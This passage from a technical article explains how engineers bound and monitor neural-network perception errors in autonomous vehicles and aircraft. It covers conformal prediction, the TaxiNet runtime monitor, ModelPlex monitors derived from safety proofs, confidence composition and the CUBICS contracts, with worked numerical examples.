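If the same 3,000 drives contain no crash, they give the same bound on crashes without any proof. Testing the contract is still useful because a network can violate it without causing a crash, so problems show up sooner. The results also remain valid if engineers switch to another controller that is provably safe under the same contract, as long as the images cover the states the new controller visits. Păsăreanu and colleagues add that images from a simulator already come in order, so engineers can check whole sequences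 of estimates against the weakest assumption.

### Error bounds from held-out data

Instead of testing a fixed bound, engineers can use conformal prediction to calculate a bound from data. They set aside N examples that they did not use for training, measure the network's error on each, and sort the errors by size. For a confidence of 1 − α, the bound is the error at position

k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

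With 999 errors and α = 1%, this is the 990th smallest error. If it is 1.7 metres, the next error will be at most 1.7 metres with a probability of at least 99%, because the next error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the errors are ranked together.

This works for any network and any distribution of errors, but it assumes that the old and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint probability. If all the old images show dry roads and the new one shows a wet road, the bound doesn't apply. The 99% is an average over possible sets of examples. For nine in ten sets of 999 errors, the true share of new errors within the bound is between about 98.4% and 99.5%.

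The errors within one drive depend on one another, so engineers cannot treat them as exchangeable. They can calculate a separate bound for each time step, using one error from each of many drives. But for 99% confidence over 600 steps, each step needs 99.998% confidence, which takes at least 59,999 drives. They can instead record only the largest error in each drive. This needs only 99 drives, but the worst moment then determines the bound for the entire drive.

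Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, observe that errors often depend more on the system's state than on the time. A camera image may blur at high speed, for example. Their method has three steps:

1. A search program divides the possible states into regions, choosing the division that gives the tightest bounds.
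2. Conformal prediction gives each region its own error bound, with confidence levels that together preserve the chosen confidence for a whole run.
3. A verifier computes all the states the system can reach if the errors stay within these bounds.

If the possible states spread over several regions, the verifier has to follow each case separately. It merges overlapping cases to keep their number manageable, which reduces precision somewhat.

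The researchers tested the method on the mountain car, a common benchmark in which a simulated car has to get up a hill, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with laser sensors. In both cases, the computed sets of states were significantly smaller than those computed with time-dependent bounds. The group's earlier paper, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), had tried the idea on the mountain car. The guarantee holds for new runs whose starting states and perception errors follow the same distribution as those in the recorded runs.

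### A monitor for the taxiing aircraft

Tests before release can't reveal that a lens will get scratched a year later. A runtime monitor checks an assumption while the system operates. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the weakest assumption about TaxiNet's estimates to build a monitor for the taxiing aircraft.

The monitor uses only the estimates to track where the aircraft must be, assuming the aircraft starts in the middle of the taxiway, pointing straight. If the first estimate makes the controller turn right, the nine-state model then places the aircraft right of the middle, pointing right. The monitor therefore accepts only estimates that lead to a left turn. If it receives any other estimate, it aborts the run before the resulting command takes effect.

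The group added the monitor to a probabilistic model with TaxiNet's measured error rates. Using the model checker PRISM, they confirmed that the aircraft in the model never leaves the taxiway or turns too far. They also found that the probability of an abort approaches 1 as runs get longer, though it rises more slowly with a more accurate version of the network.

Based on the error rates in the group's published code, the monitor rejects the next estimate 26% of the time after a right turn from the starting position. The system aborts after about 15 estimates on average. The steps in this coarse model are longer than the time between two camera images, but 15 steps is still a short trip.

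In the model, each rejected estimate would have taken the aircraft straight to the error state, so none of these aborts is a false alarm. The monitor makes the system safe, but the aircraft will often fail to reach its destination unless the network improves.

The proof also treats an abort as safe because the run ends there, but a real aircraft needs room to stop. Suppose it is 7 metres from the line with its nose pointing 12 degrees outwards, and it brakes from 5 m/s at 2 m/s². It rolls another 6.25 metres and ends up 8.3 metres from the line, off the taxiway. A stationary aircraft can also block others, a car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. The proof therefore also assumes that stopping is safe, and engineers have to justify that assumption for each system.

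The monitor also relies on the model of the aircraft's motion. If a gust pushes the aircraft to the right but the monitor still calculates that it is in the middle of the taxiway, pointing straight, the monitor will accept any estimate, including one that steers the aircraft off the taxiway.

### Monitors derived from a proof

To detect the effect of a gust, a monitor must compare the measured motion with the model. ModelPlex, the method that VerSAILLE uses to obtain its formula for permitted commands, can derive such monitors from a safety proof. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) explain the method with a water tank that must not overflow. The tank contains x litres and can hold m. The controller chooses an inflow f between −1 and 1 litre per second, where a negative value drains the tank, and can choose again after at most ε seconds. The tank provably never overflows if f is always at most (m −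 x)/ε.

Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and the controller acts at least every 2 seconds. ModelPlex produces three monitors:

- The controller monitor checks each command before it takes effect. At 99.5 litres, the inflow may be at most 0.25 litres per second. If the controller asks for more, the monitor substitutes a command that is provably safe.
- The model monitor compares successive measurements. After two seconds at 0.25 litres per second, a tank that contained 90 litres should contain 90.5. If the sensor shows 92, the tank is not behaving like the model, perhaps because a valve is stuck.
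- The prediction monitor allows for a limited deviation from the model. If the true inflow can exceed the commanded one by 0.1 litres per second, a command of 0.25 at 99.5 litres could lead to 100.2 litres. The monitor therefore permits at most 0.15.

A monitor that only checked whether the tank had overflowed would react too late. At 99.5 litres with an inflow of 1 litre per second, the tank still looks safe, but it will overflow in half a second.

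A theorem prover derives the model monitor from the statement that the model has at least one run from the previous measured state to the current one. It replaces this statement step by step with simpler ones that imply it, until only arithmetic about the measurements is left. For the tank, the resulting formula includes the condition that the new level equals the old level plus the inflow multiplied by the elapsed time. If the measurements satisfy the formula, the safety proof applies to what the system has just done. In practice, the formula needs some tolerance because no real tank follows the equation exactly.

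The monitors check the system only when a measurement is taken. Mitsch and Platzer's guarantee that the fallback command works therefore requires a known limit on how far the real system deviates from the model. Without that limit, the monitors still detect deviations at the next measurement, but the fallback command is not guaranteed to work. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors don't reveal the complete state.

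Switching to a safe fallback is an older idea, known as the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller stays in charge until a monitor detects a problem, and then a simple, verified controller takes over. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex differs because its monitors are themselves proved correct and check the physical model as well as the controller. The fallback doesn't have to complete the task. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) gives emergency braking, hovering and driving at reduced speed as examples of fallbacks.

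### Combining confidence in several assumptions

Sensor data often can't settle whether an assumption holds, but they can make it more or less likely. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, combine such partial evidence in three steps:

1. They prove the system safe under explicit assumptions.
2. They build a monitor for each assumption that estimates the probability that it holds. They calibrate the monitor on test data, so that an assumption with an estimate of 80% really does hold about 80% of the time.
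3. They combine the estimates into one confidence that the guarantee applies.

If the proof needs two assumptions, with estimates of 90% and 80%, multiplying the estimates gives 72%. The researchers also tried a weighted average, which can hide a serious problem. For estimates of 99% and 5%, an equally weighted average is 52%, while the product is about 5%.

They tested the method on the mountain car and on an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. In each case, one monitor estimated whether the system's state was in the range covered by the proof, and the other whether recent measurements fitted the equations of motion. The table compares each estimate with how often the system actually met its requirement, in percentage points:

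| | Mountain car: average error | Mountain car: worst overestimate | Underwater vehicle: average error | Underwater vehicle: worst overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 29 | 46 | 11 | 32 |
| Second monitor alone | 24 | 44 | 24 | 32 |
| Product | 13 | 18 | 11 | 18 |
| Weighted average | 22 | 47 | 19 | 42 |

The product did best, but an overestimate of 18 points is still large for a system that has to determine whether its own controller is reliable.

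The system is provably safe whenever the assumptions hold, so a monitor that never overestimates the probability that they hold also never overestimates the probability of safety.

The error bounds for the product treat the assumptions as independent once the combined confidence is known. Ruchkin and colleagues caution that the bounds may not be conservative if the assumptions share a cause of failure, such as heavy snow that affects two sensing systems at once.

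Calibration can also fail when operating conditions change. Zheng and colleagues point out that a threshold found by testing is not a formal guarantee.

### Correcting the estimates

A system can sometimes keep running after a monitor detects a problem. For a given estimate, the reversed perception contracts of Miao and colleagues give the true states that could have produced it, and the controller then receives the riskiest of them.

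Suppose the braking car's distance readings can be wrong by up to 5 metres. If the reading is 47 metres, the true distance could be anywhere from 42 to 52 metres. The correction passes on the shortest of these distances, 42 metres, so the car brakes. It will often brake earlier than necessary, but it always stops in time.

Miao and colleagues prove that this preserves safety if the true state is among those the contract allows and any command that is safe in the riskiest state is also safe in the less risky ones. Braking for an obstacle meets the second condition, but steering may not. If a car could be near either edge of its lane, steering away from one takes it towards the other.

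The researchers trained a network to learn the reversed contract from 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates, collected during three hours of simulated driving. They then tested 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the real perception software. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and those drives took on average only 2.8% longer than with perfect perception. In the remaining 12, the true state had been outside the set that the network calculated. On separate test data, the true state was inside the set 91.2% of the time, so the first condition of the proof did not hold in general.

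### Contracts with graded belief

Engineers also need to keep track of which conditions their evidence covers. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a contract with a separate guarantee for each situation, such as "rain at night". Each guarantee comes with a degree of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After r successes and s failures, these are:

- belief: r/(r + s + 2);
- disbelief: s/(r + s + 2);
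- uncertainty: 2/(r + s + 2).

The three add up to 1, and the uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates. Herd and colleagues applied the method to a network that detects people in street images:

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.347 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.350 | 0.0005 |
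| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.578 | 0.416 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.208 | 0.708 | 0.083 |

The network performed poorly in fog at dawn or dusk, which the overall detection rate of 65% does not show. That result comes from only 22 people, so an engineer could collect more data or keep the system out of such conditions. The data contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the network missed it. The simple detection rate is 0%, but the contract records an uncertainty of 67% because one example is too little evidence for a firm conclusion.

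The guarantees can also change during operation. If the system estimates an 80% probability of rain when the network makes an error, that error counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.

The method assumes a constant failure rate within each situation and never discounts old data, although a network's performance can change over time. Every new condition also multiplies the number of situations, which leaves little evidence for each. Herd and colleagues have so far tested contracts only for single components and leave combining them to future work, so CUBICS can't yet replace the proof about the whole loop.

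Zheng and colleagues warn against merging proofs, test statistics and field data into a single confidence score. An engineer can't tell from a score of 95% whether the remaining doubt concerns the brakes, the fog or the proof.

### What a monitor cannot see

A monitor can only check quantities that reach it. If the braking car's sensor fails to detect an obstacle, the monitor receives the same data as on an empty road. The monitor also can't measure the grip of a patch of ice ahead or predict how hard the car in front is about to brake. Zheng and colleagues note that other properties are observable in principle but take too long to evaluate while the system is moving.

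Consistent errors are also hard to detect. Suppose TaxiNet places the aircraft 3 metres too far to the left in every image. Its estimates then change exactly as the equations of motion predict, so a monitor that compares successive estimates does not detect the error. A second source of position data, such as satellite navigation, could reveal it.

### Who checks the monitor?

A monitor is also a program, and it reads sensors that can fail. If every checker needs another checker, the process might never end.

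For software, the chain of assumptions can be short. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) generate controllers and monitors with proofs and run them on ordinary robot hardware. They use three theorem provers and check the logic of one, KeYmaera X, in another. Engineers still have to trust a prover and the computer it runs on, but many other projects test these too. The remaining assumption is that the physical surroundings match the model, and the verified monitors check this during operation.

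Proof cannot eliminate every assumption about sensors. If engineers add a second sensor to check the first, they have to assume that the two never fail in the same way at the same time. This is usually weaker than assuming that a single camera is always right, but it still has to be tested with data. To show with 95% confidence that such joint failures occur in fewer than one drive in a million, the engineers would need about 3 million independent drives with no joint failure.
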